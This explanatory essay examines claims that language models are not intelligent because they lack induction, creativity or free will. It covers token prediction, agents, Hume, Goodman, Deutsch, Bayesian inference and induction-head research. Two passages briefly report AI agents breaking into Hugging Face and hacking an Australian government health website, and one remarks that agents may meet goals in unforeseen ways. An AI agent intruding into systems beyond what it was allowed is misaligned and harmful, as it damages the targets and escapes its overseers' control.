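# Induction, creativity and free will in language models, and the claim that they are not intelligent

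## The argument and how language models work

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do programs that write software, search the web and work on scientific problems. Since the first of these chatbots appeared, critics have argued that the models, though useful, are not intelligent because they lack an ability that intelligence requires. Some critics say this ability is induction, which means inferring a general rule, or the next case, from observed cases. Others say it is creativity, the ability to produce ideas that are new and worth having. Still others say it is free will, or at least initiative, which means starting an action or taking up a goal that no one asked for.

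Whichever ability the critic picks, the argument has the same shape:

1. Anything intelligent has ability A.
2. Language models lack ability A.
3. Therefore language models are not intelligent.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. Many readers go on to a further line:

4. Therefore language models can never match or surpass people at intellectual work.

Line 4 does not follow from line 3 without another premise, that only a system with ability A can do the work people use A for. Writers can easily leave this premise out. A comment on the German technology site Golem.de, which etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026) summarises, moves quickly from line 3 to line 4. It argues that language models are powerful but not intelligent, because intelligence is the ability to solve new problems and AI is worse at that than even goldfish. It then dismisses warnings about superintelligence,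 an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, as mostly the noise of market criers.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch faults language models for lacking creativity and free will, but not for lacking induction, because he does not think science works by induction. In the statement at the core of The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes science as "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them", not extracting theories from data. He also holds that human thinking is mainly choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. The linguist Noam Chomsky, writing with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull in the New York Times in March 2023, called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Watumull's company, Oceanit (2023),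 reproduced the phrase. Fortune (2023) took the essay to mean that the technology might never be capable of original discussion.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models fail to learn general rules. His example in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) was MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters that still got many long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus argued that a system that had learned the rule for multiplication would get 47323 × 19223 right every time, and that a close answer should not count as partly correct.

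Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now heads the company AMI Labs, doubts that language models are creative. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes a system with gigantic memory and retrieval, not one that invents new solutions. He also doubts that the models have initiative. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and attributed the break-in to inadequate containment and poor oversight.

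Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, reject the conclusion. In a comment in *Nature*, they argue that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the standards that people apply to one another. According to Erika Johnson's account of the comment for the university, they look for evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that very few humans reach the third. They also deny that autonomy is part of intelligence, which disputes line 1 for at least one of the abilities.

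### Predicting the next token

The unit that a model takes in and puts out is the token: a word, a part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. For any text so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, set out the standard formula, which in slightly expanded notation reads:

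$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid z, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *z* is the prompt, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* in the reply, and θ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "process of knowledge". The model continues with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification", and so on until it predicts a stop. If it gives "acquisition" a probability of 0.6 and the comma after it 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.3. The program running the model usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

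Pretraining sets the weights. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, describes a network as pretend neurons with pretend connections. He says the basic problem is deciding whether to make a connection stronger or weaker. For a language model, the training text determines this. The model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next and receives a penalty of −log *p*, which is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, makes the changes, and repeats the process over a large part of the public web. The average penalty falls in an almost law-like way as developers add parameters, text and computing power. *Words as Difference Makers*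 attributes the continuing belief that larger models are worth their cost to this regularity.

How narrow a skill "predicting the next token" is depends on the text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He invented a language with 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence record the scrambled board, each later symbol identifies the tile that slides into the gap, and the full stop marks a solved puzzle. A model that predicts the next symbol is choosing the next move. If it did so reliably for any scrambled board, Bhatia suggests, one could argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle.

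Most models then go through a shorter round of reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics and programming, the score can depend on whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the insides of neural networks, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens connections when answers are right and weakens them when they are wrong, billions of times over. He says that how the finished network gets its results is still one of the mysteries of AI. The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning matters for the arguments about creativity because pretraining favours whatever a human author would probably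 have written next, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers favours what is correct, even if no human author would have put it that way.

### Fixed weights, prompts and written-out reasoning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a user's corrections do not change them. François Chollet and Matthew Watson base an objection on this in their deep learning textbook, which the Japanese news site マイナビニュース quotes in *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026). They compare a trained model to a static database, which can only retrieve, and argue that its success depends on how familiar a problem is and not at all on how complex it is. They recall that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with one kilo of each is so common on the web.

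The comparison fits the weights, but the reply depends on the prompt *z* as well as on θ. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a capable model will continue with "chien", although the word "French" does not appear. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Franceschelli and Musolesi say it lets models solve tasks they have not seen before. The database in Chollet and Watson's comparison would then have to respond to instructions it has never stored, and experiments are needed to find out how far from familiar patterns it can go.

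A model can also add its own text to the input before it answers. In Marcus's multiplication, instead of producing nine digits at once, it can write that 47,323 × 19,000 is 899,137,000, then that 47,323 × 223 is 10,553,029, and then add the two to get 909,690,029. Each line becomes part of the input for the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes these intermediate tokens as the way a process persists across separate cycles of computation that otherwise keep no state. They improve answers considerably, but they are not a faithful record of how the network reached its answer, even when they read like one, so neither side can simply quote them as proof of what the model was "thinking".

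### How an agent works

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's description it works like this:

1. The program assembles an input from the user's request, the latest result from the environment and a summary of earlier rounds.
2. The model continues that text, first with some reasoning about what to do and then with an action, such as a web search or a few lines of code.
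3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the outcome to the text as an "observation" and calls the model again.
5. When the model's output contains no further action, the program stops and returns that output as the answer.

Many agents also store notes and add the relevant ones to later prompts, so something learned yesterday can affect what the agent does today without changing the weights. The model still only predicts tokens, but a computer now executes some of them as commands. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that "just next-token predictors" accurately describes the mechanism, but not that it fully describes such systems, because prediction in a loop with tools can implement a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

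### Three distinctions

A claim about "language models" may concern the bare model or an agent built on it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes this distinction from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and calls it important, but mostly ignores it for convenience, as is common. A bare model may get a long multiplication wrong, for example, while an agent built on the same model writes one line of code and reports the correct result. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) counts the use of calculators and code interpreters as evidence that the models are weak at complex mathematics. Even if that is right about the models, the agent still returns the right number, which matters to anyone asking what the technology can do.

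A critic may mean that models lack an ability now or that they could never have it. The second claim needs an argument from the way models work that holds for every future way of training them. Marcus's subtitle says that models do not truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on", but MathGLM's errors are evidence about one small model from 2023. LeCun does make something like the second claim. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that the technology is not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and he is working on a different architecture. In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), Deutsch calls AGI inevitable but very hard, and denies that progress in AI is progress towards it. He has also accepted a test that Sam Altman, the head of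 OpenAI, put to him. A future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it got to the solution.

Rapaport argues that AI as a whole can fail only if some essential part of cognition is uncomputable, and he finds no generally accepted argument that any part is uncomputable. This is compatible with LeCun's position, since a computer might be able to do what a language model cannot. In a narrower dispute about training, the blogger behind The Deep Dish maintained that AGI would need a very different kind of algorithm, and a reader answered that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning would select for creativity and agency because they are useful. Nobody has shown that either claim is true in general.

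A performance claim is about what a system can do, and a process claim is about how it does it. Franceschelli and Musolesi apply this distinction to creativity. They find some creativity in what agents produce, though not of the highest kind, and find key aspects of it missing from the process. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* makes a process claim when it says that a "reasoning" model is still completing tokens. Such a claim can be true without changing how well the model scores on tests. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in what models write, responds to the objection that its subjects merely predict tokens. It replies that this "explains a mechanism, not the finding", because it doesn't explain in advance why three models with different training should behave differently. Performance tests can count against a process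 claim when it predicts particular failures, as Chollet and Watson's does for unfamiliar problems.

In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis moves from how AI systems work to what they will be able to do. He is responding to a report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health-service website, a breach he agrees is serious. He argues that words like "thinks", "reasons" and "goals" credit machines with an understanding and intention that none has demonstrated, and that a so-called goal is only a success condition that engineers have specified. But he also treats predictions of superintelligence as "delirious" and attributes the idea of an existential danger to loose language. Those are claims about future capabilities, and they don't follow from his claims about understanding and intention. An agent with only a success condition can still search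 for ways to meet it, including ways its builders did not foresee. Lewis also argues that people are responsible for the hack, which doesn't depend on what machines will be capable of.

Critics say the *Nature* comment makes the opposite mistake, inferring thought from behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises this objection and traces the comment's claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. The objection has force if "general intelligence" refers to how a system works. But according to Johnson, Chen and his colleagues use the term to mean competence across many domains and strong performance within them.

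## What induction is, and two opposite complaints about it

Suppose a woman has watched the sun rise every morning for years. If she starts from the premise that the sun rises every day and concludes that it will rise tomorrow, she is using deduction, and her conclusion must be true if the premise is. If she starts instead from the mornings she has seen and concludes that the sun rises every day, or only that it will rise tomorrow, she is using induction. Her conclusion covers mornings she hasn't seen, so it could be false even if she has made no mistake about the past. If she asks why the sun keeps rising and proposes that the Earth is a spinning ball, she is using abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for proposing a hypothesis because it would explain an observation.

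Her rule and her explanation lead to different predictions elsewhere. "The sun rises every day" is false north of the Arctic Circle, where some winter days have no sunrise. A spinning Earth with a tilted axis accounts for those days and for what astronauts see. Deutsch (2011) points out in *The Reach of Explanations* that for someone in orbit the sun may rise every ninety minutes or not at all, and that physicists knew this from theory long before anyone went there. Abduction is not safer than induction, though. For millennia careful observers explained the same sky by a hollow sphere that turned around the Earth and carried the stars.

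### Limits on every learner

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the next case to be like the earlier ones. Logic can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in describing a morning when the sun doesn't rise. Experience can't either, because anyone who argues that induction will keep working since it has worked so far is already relying on induction. Hume concluded that people form such expectations out of habit, and no later answer has satisfied most philosophers.

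The computer scientist David Wolpert published a mathematical counterpart for machine learning in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for some inputs and must guess the answer for a new one. Of all the possible rules that agree with the answers so far, exactly half give "yes" for the new input and half give "no". If every rule were equally likely, no method could do better than tossing a coin. Any learner that does better, whether a child or a neural network, must favour some rules over others before it sees any data.

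Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed in 1955 how hard it is to say which rules induction should favour. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before 2040 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2040 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules predict different colours for any emerald first examined in 2040 or later. The date in its definition does not show that "grue" is artificial, because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before 2040, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, otherwise bleen".

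Goodman's own answer was that people should extend the words that have a long record of use in successful predictions. A language model picks up that record from its training text, where "green" is common and "grue" hardly appears outside philosophy. This gives the model much the same starting preferences as the people who wrote the text, though it doesn't solve Goodman's problem.

Some philosophers try to escape Hume's problem by basing induction on particular facts instead of a general principle. A chemist who finds that one sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of an element share a melting point, but one sample of wax lets her infer little about other waxes. The philosopher of science John Norton first sketched this view, called the material theory of induction, in 2003. In *Large Scale Induction*, he still thinks that it offers an escape from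 Hume's problem, but he calls his first analysis of the escape too hasty. An obvious worry is how the chemist came to know that samples of an element share a melting point.

### Too little induction, or nothing else

These limits apply to physicists as much as to language models, so critics who think the models are missing something have to identify a difference between the two. Critics give opposite accounts of what it is.

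One complaint is that the models do too little induction. On this view, they only retrieve the closest stored case and cannot arrive at a new rule. Examples are Chollet and Watson's comparison of a trained model to a static database and Gary Marcus's charge that MathGLM never learned the rule for multiplication.

The opposite complaint is that language models do nothing but induction. They find patterns in data, but on this view intelligence needs explanations, and explanations don't come out of data. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull make this complaint in their New York Times essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT". Their example is a dropped apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, say, or the curvature of space-time. They hold that the human mind looks for explanations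 and needs little information to find them, while ChatGPT extrapolates from correlations in an enormous amount of text.

The essay shifts between the two complaints. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) summarises the essay's view of the models as "advanced parrots". A parrot repeats what it has heard, while an engine that extrapolates goes beyond its data, even if it does so badly.

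It also contains a testable claim, that a language model would learn languages impossible for humans as readily as real ones. Wang and Ma trained copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on ordinary English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English in which the place of the negation depended on whether the sentence had an even or an odd number of words. Reversed English was the hardest, with an average penalty at the end of training up to 2.25 times as high as on ordinary English. The word-counting rule tests the claim more directly, because human grammars do not count words. English with this rule was clearly harder than ordinary English on a small set of simple sentences, but almost equally hard on a standard collection called BabyLM. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so chance may account for some of these results. The results do count against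 the idea that these models learn every kind of language equally well, but they don't show that the models are unable to learn the altered languages, as Chomsky believes people are.

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that AI lacks abduction. Using Peirce's three kinds of inference, he says that older AI programs ran on deduction from rules that programmers wrote, machine learning runs on induction, and everyday thinking depends on abduction, for which nobody has a program. In his view, more data won't help, because abduction is not just induction on a larger scale. The book predates ChatGPT. If asked why the pavement outside is wet on a sunny morning, a current chatbot will suggest overnight rain, a burst pipe or a street-cleaning lorry, which looks like abduction. Larson's defenders can answer that the model is repeating explanations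 that appear many times in its training text. That may be so, but that answer replaces the complaint that models do nothing but induction with the complaint that they retrieve what they were trained on.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study business strategy and operations, argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a language model trained on text written before the Wright brothers flew in 1903 would have repeated the view of prominent scientists that flight in a heavy machine was impossible or a long way off. The Wrights had a theory of what flight required, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. Deutsch similarly writes that people dreamed of flying for millennia but experienced only falling, and that they flew only after they had found good theories about it.

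The historical record is less one-sided than this suggests. By 1900 it also included Otto Lilienthal's glider flights and the 1896 flight of Samuel Langley's unmanned steam aircraft, which covered more than half a mile. The Wrights began with Lilienthal's tables of lift. When their gliders performed worse than they expected from the tables, they built a wind tunnel to take their own measurements. A system that only reported the majority opinion of 1900 would have missed powered flight, but an agent that can run tests and read the results has other evidence to use.

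The two complaints cannot both be true of the same behaviour, because working out the rule behind some examples takes more than retrieval. A critic can combine them only by applying them to different cases, for instance by saying that models generalise near their training data and fall back on retrieval far from it. The complaints also call for different evidence. A model that finds made-up rules that appear in no training text would refute the claim that models only retrieve. It would not refute the claim that they do nothing but induction, because anyone who makes that claim already accepts that models can find such rules.

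### Deutsch's case against induction

Deutsch goes further than Chomsky or Larson and thinks that nobody does induction, because there is no such process. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he recalls writing a student essay on the importance of doing induction right. When he showed it to his college tutor, a historian, the tutor asked whether "that Popper chappy" hadn't proved induction wrong. The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, or even make it more probable, but one black swan is enough to show it is false.

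Extended to machines, the argument has seven lines:

1. Statements about what people have observed never logically imply anything about what they have not observed.
2. A principle such as "the future will resemble the past" cannot close the gap, because the future is often unlike the past, and science often predicts that it will be.
3. It doesn't help to add that the future will at least obey the same laws as the past. That would hold under any proposed law, true or false, so it favours none of them.
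4. Even to count two experiences as repetitions of the same thing, people need a theory of which differences matter.
5. So people do not derive theories from observations. They guess theories, and use observations to choose among the guesses.
6. A program that only adjusts probabilities to fit data makes no such guesses.
7. So no program of that kind can create new explanations.

Deutsch supports line 2 with calendars. Before the year 2000 he had seen thousands of them, and the year always began with "19". Yet on 31 December 1999 he expected to see "20" at midnight, and then no "19" for 17,000 years, until the year 19000, though no one had ever observed either thing. For line 4 he returns to the sunrise. The sun still rises on a cloudy morning, and seeing it in a mirror as well as directly doesn't make two sunrises, but it takes some geometry and optics to know this.

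Line 1 is Hume's point, which hardly anyone disputes. Line 2 rules out a crude kind of induction, in which the learner extends whatever surface pattern it finds. The weak step is the one to line 5, because observations that don't imply a theory might still support it or lead someone to it. To reach line 5, Deutsch needs the further premise that nothing short of proof counts as support, which his opponents deny.

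He accepts the premise because he thinks science can do without support. As he explains Popper's account to Walker, any conjecture may enter science without being justified, and scientists drop it when someone criticises it successfully. On this account, scientists don't have to answer Hume, because they don't have to justify their theories.

We still have to choose among the theories that no one has refuted. "All emeralds are grue" has passed every test that "all emeralds are green" has passed, and a jeweller in 2040 will have to act on one of them. Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary. We could change the date in "grue" from 2040 to 2050 and the hypothesis would fit the evidence just as well, so it explains nothing. This is a sensible reason to reject it, but Deutsch is using the criterion as others use a preference for simplicity, to rank hypotheses that the evidence can't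 separate. In *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of Deutsch's view describes science as reverse-engineering a compressed model of the universe. This doesn't assume that the future will be like the past, but it does rely on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The objection raised there is that this only moves the problem of induction, because someone now has to justify the razor.

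Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues for line 6. He writes that Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in, can fine-tune existing guesses or at best choose among them, but cannot produce new ones. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, apply this to neural networks. (This is E. J. Marcus of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, not Gary Marcus.) A network that learns to tell cats from dogs may treat a green background as the sign of a dog if the dogs in its training photographs are nearly always on grass. Similarly, if a medical network's positive cases all come from university hospitals with the most advanced MRI scanners, it may rate anyone scanned on such a machine as more likely to be ill. Velthoven and Marcus compare these failures to Bertrand Russell's chicken,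 which expects food whenever the farmer appears until the day he comes to kill it.

They make the same claim about language models, which learn to produce text like their training text. They argue that new ideas can be completely unlike earlier ones. Their example is general relativity, which has no force of gravity, although Newton's theory was about one. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks.

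The network in the dogs-on-grass example really does fail, but it fails by picking the wrong rule from data that fit several. Photographs of dogs on carpets would correct it, as they would correct a child. Velthoven and Marcus also write that even if an AI produced a literal explanation, it would be up to the human user to recognise it as one. Given that condition, it is hard to see what output could count against their view.

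Lines 5 and 6 are also in tension. If induction doesn't exist, then training a network isn't induction, and a network that recognises dogs on grass and on carpets must have learned to do so in some other way. Popper's own description of learning fits training rather well. In an abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch quotes him as saying that people learn by "the method of trial and the elimination of error", and training makes repeated small corrections to a network's weights. Deutsch answers this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*: the programmers of an AI fix its objective in advance, whereas a thinker creates objectives and revises them along the way. This may be an important difference, but it concerns where goals come from, and someone could accept it without accepting anything he says about induction.

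### Weighing hypotheses

Modern defenders of induction do not think of it as extending the pattern on the surface. They describe a learner that has several hypotheses, starts with a probability for each, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. For two hypotheses *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> and data *d*, Bayes's theorem gives the rule:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid d)}{P(h_2\mid d)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(d\mid h_1)}{P(d\mid h_2)}$$

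The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the data. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the data, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis.

A game that the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised in the late 1990s shows the rule at work. Someone has a rule in mind about whole numbers from 1 to 100. She picks numbers that obey it at random, with repeats allowed, and announces 16, 8, 2 and 64. Compare "even numbers", which has 50 members, with "powers of two", which has six if 1 is left out: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If the rule is "even numbers", each announced number had a chance of 1 in 50. If it is "powers of two", each had a chance of 1 in 6. The likelihood ratio for the four together is

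$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4\approx 4{,}800$$

in favour of powers of two. Now suppose the listener began by thinking "even numbers" ten times as likely, since people choose that rule more often. After the 16 alone, "even numbers" is still slightly ahead. After the 8, "powers of two" leads by about 7 to 1, and after all four numbers by about 480 to 1. Put another way, if the rule were "even numbers", there would be only about one chance in 4,800 that all four picks would happen to be powers of two.

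None of the four numbers refutes "even numbers", so simple falsification, as with the black swan, would not favor either rule. A Popperian could treat such an improbable result as a refutation, but that is much the same as weighing probabilities. The calculation depends on how she chose the numbers. If she had drawn them from all hundred and then said whether each one obeyed the rule, both hypotheses would have predicted her four answers perfectly, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

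Likelihood alone favours a bare list of the cases seen so far. Compared with "powers of two", the rule "powers of two except 32" makes the data about twice as probable because it has only five members, and "2, 8, 16 or 64" makes them about five times as probable because it has only four. A learner with no preference for simpler rules would therefore turn into the database that Chollet and Watson describe. Giving contrived rules a low starting probability prevents this, but someone has to say which rules are contrived, which is Goodman's problem again.

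Deutsch accepts Bayes's theorem. He tells Walker that it is the right tool for working out, say, how surprising it is that your milkman was born in the same small village as you. But he rejects the idea that knowledge grows when people raise their probabilities for true theories, relying on a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose the theory about a die roll is "it is a six" and the evidence is "it is even". The evidence raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the theory into two statements that together imply it, "it is even" and "it is a six or odd". The evidence raises the probability of "even" from 1/2 to 1, but this is just deduction, because "even" is the evidence itself. It lowers the probability of "a six or odd" from 2/3 to 1/3. Popper and Miller conclude that the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence has lost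 probability, so there is no inductive support.

The arithmetic is right, and a similar result holds for any theory that the evidence leaves uncertain. The dispute is over whether "a six or odd" is the part of "a six" that goes beyond the evidence. It is a strange candidate, since most of the rolls that would make it true are odd. A gambler who learns that the roll was even has good reason to accept shorter odds on a six, however anyone divides up the statement.

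### Where the hypotheses come from

The game doesn't explain where the guesses come from. Whoever set up the calculation supplied both "even numbers" and "powers of two". If the real rule had been "numbers of houses on my street with a red door", the listener could have kept updating forever without finding it. Deutsch makes this point when he says that updating only chooses among guesses, and the point doesn't depend on the proof about probabilities.

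Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, published an answer in 1964: include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Write the observations so far as a string *x* of zeros and ones. The probability of *x* is then

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program *p* that makes a general-purpose computer *U* print a string beginning with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count most. To predict the next digit, the learner compares *M* for *x* followed by 0 with *M* for *x* followed by 1. Solomonoff later proved that if a program generates the data, even one that uses randomness, the learner's total expected squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs.

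Such a learner would handle the calendar correctly. If it sees the years from 1900 to 1999 in order, "add one each time" is a very short program that fits all of them. "Add one, but keep 19 in front and start the last two digits again after 99" fits them too, but needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes ten more bits, the second program starts out about a thousand times less likely, and it stays that way because both programs fit the data equally well. The learner therefore expects 2000. If it keeps adding one, the next year to begin with "19" is 19000, so it also predicts Deutsch's gap of 17,000 years, which no one has observed.

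Deutsch would be right about a learner that saw only the first two digits of the year, day after day. It would expect another "19", but so would a person who had seen nothing else and knew nothing about numbers. Deutsch expected "20" because he knew how counting works, and in Solomonoff's scheme "the numbers count up" is one more hypothesis that the data can support.

Nobody can run the scheme, however, because some programs never finish and there is no general method for telling which. A version with limits on length and running time is possible, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of exactly 100 bits, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to get through them. The choice of computer matters too. A programming language with a built-in command for "grue" would make grue hypotheses short. Enough data will outweigh that choice, but with only a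 few observations the choice can determine the result.

Deutsch would add that a program can predict the data without explaining anything. He says astrophysics is about what stars are, not what people will see when they look up. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the shortest program that reproduces centuries of observations of the night sky might well contain a model of a rotating Earth and distant stars. If it did, it would be hard to identify any difference between the program and an explanation, except that someone understands the explanation.

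The more serious difficulty is how long the search takes. A learner that cannot get through every hypothesis needs a way to come up with good guesses early. People can do this, partly because, according to Deutsch, they are born with expectations and make new theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas" in order to improve on them. Nobody knows in detail how they do it so well. A language model draws on the ideas in its training text. It can write out a dozen candidate rules for a set of examples, starting with the more likely ones, and a program can check each against the data. The model then supplies the guesses that Bayesian updating cannot, and experiments can test whether those guesses include rules that its training text does not contain.

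## Experiments on whether language models find general rules

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to work out a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one obeyed the rule. When they felt ready, they announced what they thought the rule was. Someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 hears "yes" both times and may announce "even numbers going up by two", but the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), six of the 29 got it right on their first attempt and 21 got it eventually.

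Anyone who has found such a rule should be able to state it and apply it to new cases, for example by saying that 5, 9, 30 obeys it. Finding the rule usually takes a third ability, choosing tests that would reveal a wrong guess. The triple 1, 2, 3 is a good test of "even numbers going up by two", because that guess predicts a "no" and Wason would have said "yes". People can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone with that wrong rule will still classify 30, 32, 34 correctly, so right answers on new cases are weak evidence that someone has found the rule if the new cases look like the old ones.

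A language model may also appear to find a rule that it has merely remembered from its training text. In the most useful experiments, researchers therefore invent a rule, or scatter the evidence for it so that no single document contains the rule.

### Picking up a pattern from the prompt

The network behind a language model has many layers, and most of them contain components known as attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from those with the highest weights. Two heads working together can carry out a simple kind of induction. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name Velda Murrick, and "Velda" turns up again a page later:

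1. A head in an early layer looks one place back from every token and adds what is there to the network's description of the token. The description of "Murrick" now includes the fact that "Velda" came just before it.
2. When the text reaches the second "Velda", a head in a later layer searches for a token that "Velda" came just before. It finds "Murrick".
3. The later head copies "Murrick" forward, which makes it a more probable next token.

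Researchers call the later component an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) noted that these heads can work on text unlike anything in training, as long as the beginning of the prompt is representative of the rest. The paper also proposed that they play a major role in in-context learning in general, in large models as well as tiny ones.

The basic rule here is that whatever followed a token before will follow it again. Deutsch uses the example of calendars to attack this crude form of induction.

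Later experiments confirmed part of Olsson's proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three models that were learning made-up token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces how ordinary training produces these heads in very small networks.

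The broader proposal has needed revision. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared twelve models and found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on a different set of heads, which encode the task itself, such as "translate into French". This was especially true of the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so the copying mechanism may be a step towards a more abstract one.

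Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, approached the same ability from the theory of probability. They proposed that a model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept that they share. In symbols,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the continuation and *c* runs over the possible concepts. Suppose the prompt is "2: 4, 3:". Doubling, squaring and adding two all turn 2 into 4. If they are equally probable, the prediction for 3 is divided equally between 6, 9 and 5. Once the prompt reads "2: 4, 3: 9, 5:", only squaring fits, and the prediction is 25. This is Tenenbaum's number game again, except that nobody hands the learner a list of hypotheses, because it has acquired them in pretraining.

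Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks and artificial documents. The networks learned tasks from examples in the prompt, but their answers also depended on the order of the examples. Bayes's theorem gives the same result for independent examples in any order, so the networks followed it only approximately. Most of the early evidence came from such toy settings, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models.

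*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function that were not in their pretraining. This is some evidence against the claim that models only retrieve, looking up stored concepts instead of stored cases. A critic could otherwise make that claim while accepting all the earlier points.
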